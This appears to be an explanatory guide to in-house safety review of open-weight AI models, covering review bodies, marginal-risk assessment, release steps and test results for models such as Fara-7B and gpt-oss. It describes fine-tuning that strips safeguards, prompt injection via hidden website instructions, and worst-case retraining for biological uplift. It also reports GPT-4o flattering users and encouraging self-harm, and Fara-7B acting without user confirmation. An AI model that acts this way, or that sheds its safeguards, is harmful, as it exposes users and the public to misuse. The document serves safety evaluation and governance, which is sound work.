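# In-house safety review of open AI models: review teams, release decisions and responsible-use guidelines

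## What is an in-house safety review, and what changes when a model's weights are public?

In an in-house safety review, an AI developer's own staff check a model, dataset or research project before anyone outside can use it. The reviewers ask what the work is for, how someone could misuse it, where it fails and whether the developer should publish it as it stands. A release review is a check of finished or nearly finished work that ends in a decision to release, change, delay or withhold it.

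*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* describes in-house safety review in some detail. It comes from Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, and covers foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can put them to many uses. Even for a narrow-purpose model that the developer means to publish openly, the guidance recommends testing for unfairness and harmful outputs, and considering foreseeable unintended uses as well as intended ones. The developer should also record its methods and results, adapt its release plans to what it finds, and have rules on when not to release a model at all. If the model could injure someone or affect their legal position, the guidance calls for reviewers from several fields, including security and social science. These recommendations are only advice, and practice falls short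 of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Research, audits and government testing

Safety research aims at knowledge that applies beyond one product. For instance, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out sixteen unsolved problems, including how to train a model so that its safeguards survive tampering. A reviewer cannot wait for solutions, because she has to assess one model before its planned release date with whatever methods exist at the time.

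Sources define "audit" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as a formal review against standards or policies, by insiders or an independent third party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term for outsiders who verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. In this narrower sense, audits complement internal review rather than replace it. Outside assessments are only partly independent, because developers can still influence their timing, scope and publication.

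External review comes closest to in-house review in embedded assessments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how these give independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, did the first one at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Embedded evaluators do not work for the developer, and the early assessments were short and narrow.

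Government testers answer to the public and often assess a whole class of models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A reviewer can learn something from such an estimate about the environment a new model will enter, but it doesn't settle whether to publish that model.

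### Weights, artifacts and model cards

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. People often call both "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence and did not release the training code.

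The *International AI Safety Report 2026* orders models by how open they are, from those no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone can download, and finally to weights, data and code without restrictions on use. One step matters far more than the others to a safety reviewer, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places it at the point where the weights become publicly downloadable.

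A research artifact is anything that a project releases for others to use, such as a model, a dataset, code or a demo. Developers keep more control over some artifacts than others. They can take down a demo on their own server in minutes, but once people have copied a dataset, it is as hard to recall as a set of model weights.

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), observing that people choosing a trained model had no way to understand its effects before they used it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarises the nine sections they proposed. One covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, along with out-of-scope uses that a reader might easily confuse with the intended ones. Others give the licence, a contact and how the developer measured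 performance. Cards have since become the main place where developers disclose limitations and safety tests, though Ziosi and colleagues call their adoption uneven. The card matters more when a model's weights are open, because it may be the only guidance from the developer that a downloader sees.

### What the developer loses on release day

A developer can quickly remedy a serious fault found after launch if the model runs only on its own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering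 the weights, but it had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing copies people had already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights removes other controls besides withdrawal. The operator of a hosted model can watch for patterns of abuse, close a customer's account or tighten the filters that screen requests and answers, because every request passes through the operator's machines. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their requests, and can delete any filter that came with it. The developer can release a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

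Downloaders can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can remove the refusals that a developer trained in. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite work in which a small number of harmful examples was enough and the safeguarded model itself could generate them. People can also weaken safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. Once a skilled team has shared an unsafe version, users who couldn't have made it themselves can download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

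The reviewer of a hosted model can test the system as the company will run it, with filters and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues argue that the reviewer of an open-weight model has to estimate the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from the weights, and should treat a given level of capability as more worrying than she would if the model were behind a controlled interface. Their framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so it includes an open-weight developer's view.

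Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data is a safeguard that can last after the weights are public, because the model has no knowledge of them for a misuser to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this filtering resists malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. The results are mixed. Casper and colleagues point to an attempt at such filtering on gpt-oss that did not work, and a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. The developer has to make this choice before training, long before a release review.

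The contrast with hosted models has limits. Users can also bypass a hosted model's safeguards with prompts, and closed weights could be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known, publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Taking down published weights, as Microsoft has done with some of its own models, may still keep casual users from finding a copy, but determined users will find one if anybody has stored or reposted it.

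### Partnership on AI's release categories

Partnership on AI fits its advice to the kind of model and the kind of release. It distinguishes four kinds of release:

| Release type | What people outside the developer get |
|---|---|
| Open access | At least the weights, perhaps also code and data |
| Restricted API and hosted access | Use through an interface that the developer controls, without possession of the model |
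| Closed development | Nothing for the public; a few external testers may have access |
| Research release | A model, demo or fine-tuned version that demonstrates a research idea |

Most of the output of research institutes fits the category "research release." A release may belong there if it is meant to show research artifacts, if a commercial user would have to do significant further work on it, or if it is less capable and less robust than commercial products. Small individual projects do not count as research releases.

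The research release category has a weakness when applied to open models, because it describes why a developer publishes a model, while the other three categories describe what outsiders can do with it. Partnership on AI says research releases go out "in a restricted manner", yet a research group that posts its weights for anyone to download also meets the test for open access. The research label may justify a lighter review if the model is weak, but the developer still cannot recall the weights. The guidance notes that developers who release weights will in effect be unable to shut down the systems that others build on them.

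### Marginal risk

If a reviewer asked only whether someone could do harm with a model, she would have to reject nearly everything, search engines included. The usual answer is to ask about marginal risk: how much risk the release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method around the idea for open models. A submission to the US government that Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, published that March sets out its steps. The assessor

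1. names the threat, meaning who would do what to whom;
2. describes the attacks and defences that exist without the model;
3. gathers evidence of what the model adds;
4. asks how well defences could adapt;
5. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

The signatories applied this to the literature on seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. For six of them, existing studies gave no persuasive evidence of added risk, usually because nobody had made the comparison with existing tools or considered how defences would respond. For the seventh, child sexual abuse material, a complete analysis showed an added risk that existing measures did not address. In their own preliminary assessments, the signatories found the added risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery. The lack of persuasive evidence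 does not show that there was no risk, and the finding on software vulnerabilities dates from when open models were much less capable, so a reviewer today would have to repeat the comparison with existing tools.

The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. According to Zhang, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge before publishing it, and the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Other leading open models scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b. The release seems to add little compared with those open models, but a good deal more compared with a world in which nobody could download such a model.

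Ziosi and colleagues find that developers measure marginal risk against several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each developer compares its new model with somebody else's latest release, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total keeps rising, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Marginal risk is still the most sensible measure for a single release, but it needs to be paired with a fixed reference point, such as the tools available before any of these models. Tse and colleagues add that developers should periodically check whether the accumulated increases warrant a different release threshold.

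### The case for openness and the case for caution

One argument for publishing a model's weights is that outsiders can then check the developer's claims, study the model's internal workings and try attacks that a hosted interface would block. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, concludes that openness can improve safety through this scrutiny and by letting many groups build defences. Developers such as Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, argue for fully open models because replication often takes more than the weights. Open weights also allow a hospital to use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect to adapt a model to it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from Nvidia that Microsoft,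 Meta and Hugging Face also signed, argues that defenders against cyberattack need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure.

The case for caution is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The worry about more capable models is that they could cause harm on a larger scale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that a strong enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign takes years, so attackers would have an advantage even if defenders had the same model. He opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.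 *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models in tiers tied to concrete safety tests, and for withholding any model that cannot pass them.

Both sides have a financial interest. Developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Still, the two sides partly agree. The Nvidia letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and hard to trace, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree about whether wide access to a given capability helps defenders more than attackers. The answer probably differs between software, where a defender can often patch a flaw quickly, and biology, where the defence may take years.

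## Who does the reviewing, and what is a single point of contact for?

Several kinds of body can carry out an in-house review, and a large developer may use more than one. They differ in who sits on them, what prompts a review, and whether they can stop a release or only advise on it.

| Arrangement | Who sits on it | What brings work to it | Advises or decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing safety team | Full-time specialists | Routine testing, requests from project teams | Usually advises |
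| Panel of senior staff (Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council) | Executives and senior experts | Research, projects and collaborations, above all those with the highest impact | Advises |
| Named officer (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer) | One member of staff | Risk assessments, deployment plans, major contracts, reports of rule-breaking | Decides, with the chief executive |
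| Network of trained staff | Researchers who do this part-time | Questions from colleagues in their own group | Advises |
| Committee of the board (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee) | Company directors | Major model releases | Can delay a launch, with the full board |

The three named examples come from companies that run their best-known models on their own servers. A developer that publishes weights can set up the same kinds of bodies, but those that work mainly after launch will be much less useful to it.

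### Standing teams

A standing team tests models, advises the groups that build them, and applies what it learns from each release to the next. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. During training, the builders may regularly run development evaluations to see whether the model is improving. Assurance evaluations come before the decision on public release and use prompts that the builders have not seen. If the builders knew the prompts, they might train the model on them, even by accident, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how the model responds to other prompts. The testers therefore need to work somewhat separately from the builders, although they also rely on them for information.

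Google has changed its view of how close responsible-AI teams should be to the people building models. In 2024 it moved such teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for the global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy.

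The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect their users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so would no longer know which questions to ask. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models. Both statements were predictions made before the move. A developer of any size can reduce the risk of reviewers losing access by writing down which data, training plans and early results they may see, whichever department they belong to.

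### Google DeepMind's councils and its launch forum

The Responsibility and Safety Council is a panel of senior Google DeepMind staff. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page, online in March 2026, lists the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, as the Council's co-chairs. The Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published statement of how it intends to develop AI, and advises the teams doing the work. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from much more powerful future systems.

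An advisory panel can still change what a company does. Weidinger and colleagues report that the councils can request new safety research. In one case, reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias across the two. Researchers then adopted the best existing tests and developed new ones. The account comes from Google's own staff, but it describes a specific result, which is rare in this field.

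Google's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications built on the models are reviewed separately. A DeepMind researcher may therefore take advice from the Responsibility and Safety Council and still need the forum's approval. Google's report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which makes recommendations about long-term questions.

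The Council's present role is hard to establish. The February 2025 version of Google's safety framework for its most capable models listed the Council among the bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. The governance section of the April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), names no council and mentions only "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures". The web page that names the two chairs predates the reorganisation of September 2026, so the membership may have changed.

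This vagueness matters most for open weights. Under the framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level would normally need strong protection against theft of its weights. Google can accept weaker protection if it assesses that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". In the governance section, Google does not identify who makes that assessment, though it may be the hardest decision in the document.

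### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the job to one designated member of staff. This person approves relevant development and deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the policy has enough resources, interprets it in doubtful cases and receives reports of violations.

The officer's main decisions concern Risk Reports, which set out the catastrophic risks of Anthropic's models and the measures against them. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect the company's plans. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose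 the directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy.

The two of them cannot decide alone when a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes a similar rule in an earlier version of the policy. Such a rule would suit open models well, because nearly every case for publishing weights rests on marginal risk, and the developer has an obvious motive to choose a comparison that makes the added risk look small.

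Having one officer makes it clear whose approval is missing. But the arrangement depends heavily on that person's judgement, and the procedure for Risk Reports does not cover a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. The arrangement is also limited to catastrophic risks, so somebody else has to review releases that could do serious harm in other ways, such as a dataset that exposes private information.

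Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release, and adds a separate analysis when it launches a significantly more capable model. A periodic report is useful to a company that can restrict a hosted model after reading it. A developer of open-weight models would need the officer's decision before every upload.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Directors can overrule a chief executive, but staff reviewers ordinarily cannot. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee first spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, and OpenAI then made the committee an independent oversight committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names four members: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army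 general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. It also receives reports on monitoring after release, and it reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI launched in September 2024. The announcement, published that month, doesn't mention any launch that the committee had delayed. OpenAI has changed its corporate structure since then, so the committee's membership and exact powers may be different now.

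A power to delay releases suits open weights well, but its value depends on what reaches the directors. They work part-time, see only major releases, and rely on management and staff for information. A board committee can be the last check on a few important decisions, but someone below it has to do the testing and recognise which decisions are important.

### Trained researchers inside project groups

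A developer can also train one researcher in each group to recognise common safety problems. This researcher spends a few hours a week answering colleagues' questions, helps them fill in review forms and passes difficult cases to the central team. Software companies have long done the same for security, usually calling these people "security champions".

Such a researcher hears about a project months before a central reviewer would, and she understands its technical details. But she is judging her friends' work, and perhaps her manager's, while her career depends mostly on her research. It seems sensible to let her refer any project to the central team but approve only the most routine releases.

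### Should reviewers advise or decide?

Researchers will probably bring a half-formed worry to an adviser sooner than to someone who can block their project. An adviser can also help redesign the work without defending a verdict on it later. But a project leader facing a deadline can ignore the advice. A reviewer who makes the release decision is harder to ignore, though teams may tell her less and she comes under direct pressure to release on time.

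One remedy is to make advice harder to reject. The reviewers put their recommendation in writing, and a project leader who disagrees has to reply in writing and get a more senior manager to sign the reply. The manager is then responsible for the decision, and there is a record if something goes wrong.

Advice alone is not enough for an open-weight model. If reviewers can only advise, the project leader can upload the weights without anyone's consent, and the release cannot be undone. At least one person or body outside the project should have to consent before the upload. The simplest way to enforce this is to give project teams no access to the account that publishes models. The same people can advise during the project and decide at the end, provided the researchers always know whether they are getting advice or a decision.

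Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that leading laboratories should review research internally before publication. They were slightly more divided on open release, with 13.7% disagreeing with a statement against unsafe open-sourcing, one of the highest levels of disagreement among the fifty practices in the survey. The survey measured opinion and did not compare different forms of review body, and there do not seem to be any published results that do. The companies describe their review bodies' powers and duties, but not how many releases those bodies changed, delayed or refused.

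### What a single point of contact does

A single point of contact is one named person, team or address to which all safety questions and review requests go first. The person or team responsible records each request, finds the people who have to answer it and keeps asking until they do. The contact does not have to be an expert on everything or make the final decision.

Suppose a research group wants to publish a dataset of posts from a patients' forum. A lawyer checks whether the forum's terms allow copying, an ethics adviser considers whether the patients would have expected this use, and a security specialist tests whether someone could identify the writers. All three may do good work and clear the dataset without anyone asking whether a model trained on it could repeat a patient's story word for word. Or the group may consult only the lawyer because she is the one they know. A single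 point of contact who sees the whole request can notice these gaps and tell the group when its review is complete.

A single point of contact helps the newest people most. A doctoral student on a three-month internship will not know which of several councils handles her project and may be reluctant to ask a vice-president, but she can write to a published address.

People outside the organization also need an address for reporting problems. A user may find that a model gives dangerous medical advice, reveals someone's telephone number or stops refusing harmful requests after a simple change to the prompt. After release, user reports are among the few sources of information available to a developer of open weights. The address belongs on the model card, which is usually included with the download.

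The developer should explain on the card that it can respond to a report by correcting the card, publishing a repaired version, warning known users or asking a hosting site to remove a harmful derivative. Many reports will concern versions that somebody else has fine-tuned, so the developer should also use the card to ask for the exact name and source of the model.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees: an emergency system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for concerns and suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. One inbox would handle both emergencies and accusations badly, because an emergency needs an answer within minutes and an accusation needs confidentiality. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigns duties to a post rather than a named person, so the text stays correct when the holder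 changes. For outside users, too, a monitored address attached to a role is safer than an individual's email.

### Where a single contact fails

If every request goes through a single contact, requests wait whenever that person is busy. Researchers who have waited two weeks for an answer to a simple question will stop asking, and the contact will then hear only about projects whose leaders are unusually patient or already worried. Holidays, illness and resignation cause the same problem more suddenly. The first remedy is a deputy who can read the same inbox and records and who learns the work by handling some requests even in normal weeks.

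The second is a published response time, for example two working days for a first answer and ten for a short review. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the request should go automatically to the next person up, and the release should wait until somebody has decided. If silence counted as approval, an overworked team would release models that nobody had checked, which is unacceptable when the weights are public. If silence blocked the release with no escalation, one slow reviewer would have an unintended veto.

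The contact also commonly has responsibility without authority. Everyone regards safety as her job, but she cannot see the training data, postpone a launch or make a project leader reply. When something goes wrong, she takes the blame for a decision she did not make. A written escalation route helps. It should state who hears an unresolved disagreement first, who hears it next, how long each has and who can stop the release in the meantime. It should also say that the contact can use it without her manager's permission.

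Some complaints will be about the contact herself or the person she reports to. Anthropic's policy lets staff choose who receives a report of a suspected breach, and the choices include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. A small institute can do the same by publishing the name of one trustee or director beside the address for ordinary questions.

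### How much can three reviewers do?

The number of reviewers limits all these arrangements. The following figures are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. An institute has 3 reviewers and makes 40 releases a year, 6 of them major. Each reviewer can spend 100 days a year on release reviews, which gives the team 300 reviewer-days. The rest of their time goes to advice for early projects, reports from users and guidelines. A full review takes 30 reviewer-days, and checking a short form takes 2.

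| Policy | Reviewer-days needed | Reviewer-days available |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all 40 releases | 1,200 | 300 |
| Short form for 34, full review of 6 | 68 + 180 = 248 | 300 |
| Short form for all 40 | 80 | 300 |

Only the mixed policy gives each release the review it needs in the days the team has. Reviewing everything in full would take four times as many days. Sharing the time equally would give each release seven and a half days, which is far too little to test a major model and more than a corrected dataset or a small code library needs. Using short forms for everything would leave the team with plenty of time but the major models almost unexamined.

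Even the mixed policy leaves just 52 days to spare. If one of the 34 small releases turns out to need a full review, the total rises to 278 days. If two do, it reaches 308, which is over the team's limit. Losing one reviewer for a year would cut the supply to 200 days, well below what the planned work requires. If trained researchers in the project groups prepared the forms well enough to cut checking from two days to one per release, the team would gain 34 days, enough for one more full review.

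Annual totals also don't show when releases arrive, and research groups tend to finish their work before the same conferences. Three major releases in one month need 90 reviewer-days, but three full-time reviewers have only about 60. The institute then has to move a launch or accept a weaker review. Moving a launch is much easier if the reviewers heard about it three months earlier, so the contact has a practical reason to keep a list of planned releases as well as current requests.

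The short form has to identify releases that seem minor but need a full review. Size alone is a poor guide, because a modest model fine-tuned on hazardous material may deserve more attention than a large one with the same capabilities as last year's model. The form should cover what is new, where the data came from and whether the project weakened any safeguard. Certain answers should lead to a full review, whatever the project leader thinks of the risk.

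Google uses a comparable filter for new versions of its most capable models. Before a new model's first external deployment, it fully assesses the model's dangerous capabilities. For each later version, it first looks at features such as origin, size, input types and scores on general tests, and it may add light versions of the dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version seems capable enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download cannot use that exception, because it cannot keep the number of users small.

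## What happens in a release review, step by step?

A release review begins when a project team asks to publish something, and monitoring for problems continues after the decision. Microsoft, which publishes open-weight models as well as hosted products, has described this process in more detail than most developers have. It groups its checks under "map", "measure" and "manage". It takes these headings from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST and adds a separate review before release. The eight steps below follow roughly the same order in more detail.

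| Step | Who supplies what | What can send the project back |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Project leader: exact version, data sources, intended users, release date | Missing facts, or weights that are still changing |
| Sorting by risk | Project team: answers to factual questions | Answers that do not match the data or design |
| Naming harms | Team, reviewers and outside specialists: who could get hurt, and how | An obvious harm missing from the list |
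| Tests | Team: routine results. Separate testers: attacks and retraining | A result beyond a limit set in advance |
| Mitigations | Team: changes to data, training or release plan | A fix that fails a second test |
| Documentation | Team: draft model card. Reviewers: a check against the results | A claim that no test supports |
| Decision | Reviewers: recommendation. Decision-maker: signed reason | Serious risk or weak evidence |
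| Follow-up | Users: reports. Single point of contact: records and replies | A new fault, which leads to a new version and a new review |

This section also applies each step to an example model, whose details are all invented. Suppose the institute with three reviewers from the staffing example has fine-tuned an existing open-weight model of 7 billion parameters to search medical literature. A doctor types a question, and the model writes search queries, ranks the articles they return and summarises the best ones with citations. The team wants to publish the weights at a conference in ten weeks.

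### Request

The project leader sends the request to the single point of contact. The most important detail in the request is the exact model version, because otherwise the team might upload weights that the reviewers didn't test.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal tool, introduced in 2024, that puts the requirements of the company's Responsible AI Standard, its rulebook for building AI, into one workflow. A dashboard shows which teams have completed the requirements. Employees called Responsible AI Champs, who work in the product groups, help colleagues prepare to meet the expert reviewers.

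The literature team's first request comes back the same day. The project leader described the training data as "published medical articles", but the file list includes 12,000 case reports, each about a single patient. The contact asks for the licences and asks why the team included the case reports. The team also has to stop training and give the weights a version number.

### Sorting by risk

Microsoft sorts its releases by having employees answer a small set of factual questions, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Software then sends them the requirements that fit their project. Microsoft added quality checks to catch misclassified releases. Factual questions work better than asking a team how risky its project is, because anyone can check whether a model was trained on patient records, while a researcher keen to publish may honestly believe her model is harmless.

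High-impact projects go to the Sensitive Uses programme, which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs. A project qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The programme's staff include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists. They advise the project team and then issue requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules. A panel of experts from elsewhere in the company helps with complex cases.

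A model's capabilities can also trigger a review. In an account of its policies written for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. The companies set up this review process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to the board before its first release or a later deployment. Staff gave the board detailed records of the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that contained the model, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

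That account is three years old, and the board may have changed or closed since. Microsoft now checks its own most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities and assesses a model more deeply if it finds any, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

Open weights weaken both kinds of sorting. When outsiders build the products, the developer can't use a later product review to catch what the model review missed. An open model also has no fixed use, so the reviewers have to consider what people are likely to do with it as well as its intended use. The literature model is small and would not reach any capability threshold, but the institute gives it a full review of 30 reviewer-days because a wrong summary could lead a doctor to injure a patient.

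### Naming the harms

General categories such as "misinformation" are too vague to test. In its review of Copilot Health, a hosted service that answers health questions, Microsoft identified two specific risks: answers not based on credible medical sources, and answers made without enough information about the user. For instance, someone who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight, which could make the symptom much more serious. A software engineer might not think of that, so the people naming the harms should include someone who knows the field.

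Fara-7B shows how to organise the list. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, describe this open-weight model, which Microsoft published in November 2025 and which operates a web browser on a user's behalf. It looks at screenshots and decides where to click and what to type, so it can fill in forms or book a table. They grouped the harms by how they begin:

- the user asks for something harmful, such as buying illegal drugs;
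- the model makes a mistake in a harmless task, such as sending an email to the wrong person;
- a website deceives the model, for example with hidden instructions.

Each group needs its own tests and remedies. For example, teaching a model to refuse drug purchases does not stop it from sending an email to the wrong address.

For the literature model, the reviewers consult a hospital pharmacist and a medical librarian. The pharmacist expects patients to use it too, and to ask it what dose to take. The librarian worries about citations to articles that do not exist and summaries that leave out trials with contrary results. The reviewers add that the model might repeat a patient's story from a case report, and that someone might use it to collect knowledge about dangerous pathogens. They write down a test and a limit for each harm before anyone sees a result, because a team close to its deadline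 will be tempted to call whatever score it got acceptable.

### Testing the model as released

Testers first try to make the model fail, which developers call red teaming. This shows what can go wrong but not how often, so they then run a fixed set of prompts to measure how common each failure is and whether a safeguard reduces it. Microsoft repeats its attacks because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer in 5% of attempts, testers will probably miss it in one attempt but have a 64% chance of finding it in twenty (1 − 0.95²⁰).

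Awadallah and colleagues compared Fara-7B with two other models that operate a browser: OpenAI's closed model computer-use-preview, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an earlier open-weight model that started from the same base model as Fara-7B.

| Test | Fara-7B | OpenAI's model | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused, public test | 94.2% | 84.6% | 3.8% |
| Harmful tasks refused, Microsoft's own test | 81.9% | 69.3% | 5.4% |
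| Ordinary web tasks completed, Microsoft's own test | 38.4% | 25.7% | 19.5% |

Fara-7B did better than both, but Microsoft had trained it on data similar to the company's own refusal test. It still failed to refuse about 20 of the test's 111 harmful tasks.

The team also tested whether the model asked the user before taking a step that needed permission, such as making a purchase. It did so in 19 of 23 tasks. In two of the four failures, it only marked an email as read. In another, it liked a post, as the user had asked, but in the last, it published a post without confirmation. The team acknowledges that the sample is small. The result is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 95%.

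In 13 further tasks, the testers tried to deceive the model with traps such as phishing. It avoided harm in nine. In the other four, it followed links to files on the computer, but the browser's sandbox, which isolates the browser from the rest of the machine, blocked them. Only users who have the same sandbox get this protection. Microsoft recommends one in its announcement, *Fara-7B*, but cannot make anyone use it.

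### What open weights add to the tests

All these results describe Fara-7B as Microsoft published it. Awadallah and colleagues report no safety test of a retrained version, although anyone can retrain the model. The comparison with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a browser agent that people could already download and that refused almost nothing, gives a rough idea of what such a test might have found. Fara-7B completed nearly twice as many of the ordinary tasks in Microsoft's test, so a version without refusals might be considerably more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. The published figures don't show how much more useful, because the team did not measure how well either model carries out harmful tasks.

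In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer trains a copy of the model to be as dangerous as it can make it, then tests that copy before releasing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the baseline for human experts. The method is necessary because a score based on refusals doesn't show what the model knows.

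OpenAI considered a misuser who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Its staff first trained a version that almost never refused and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology, where the model could browse the web, and in cybersecurity. They did not publish the weights of these versions or the details of the training.

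They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every version scored below o3, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints.

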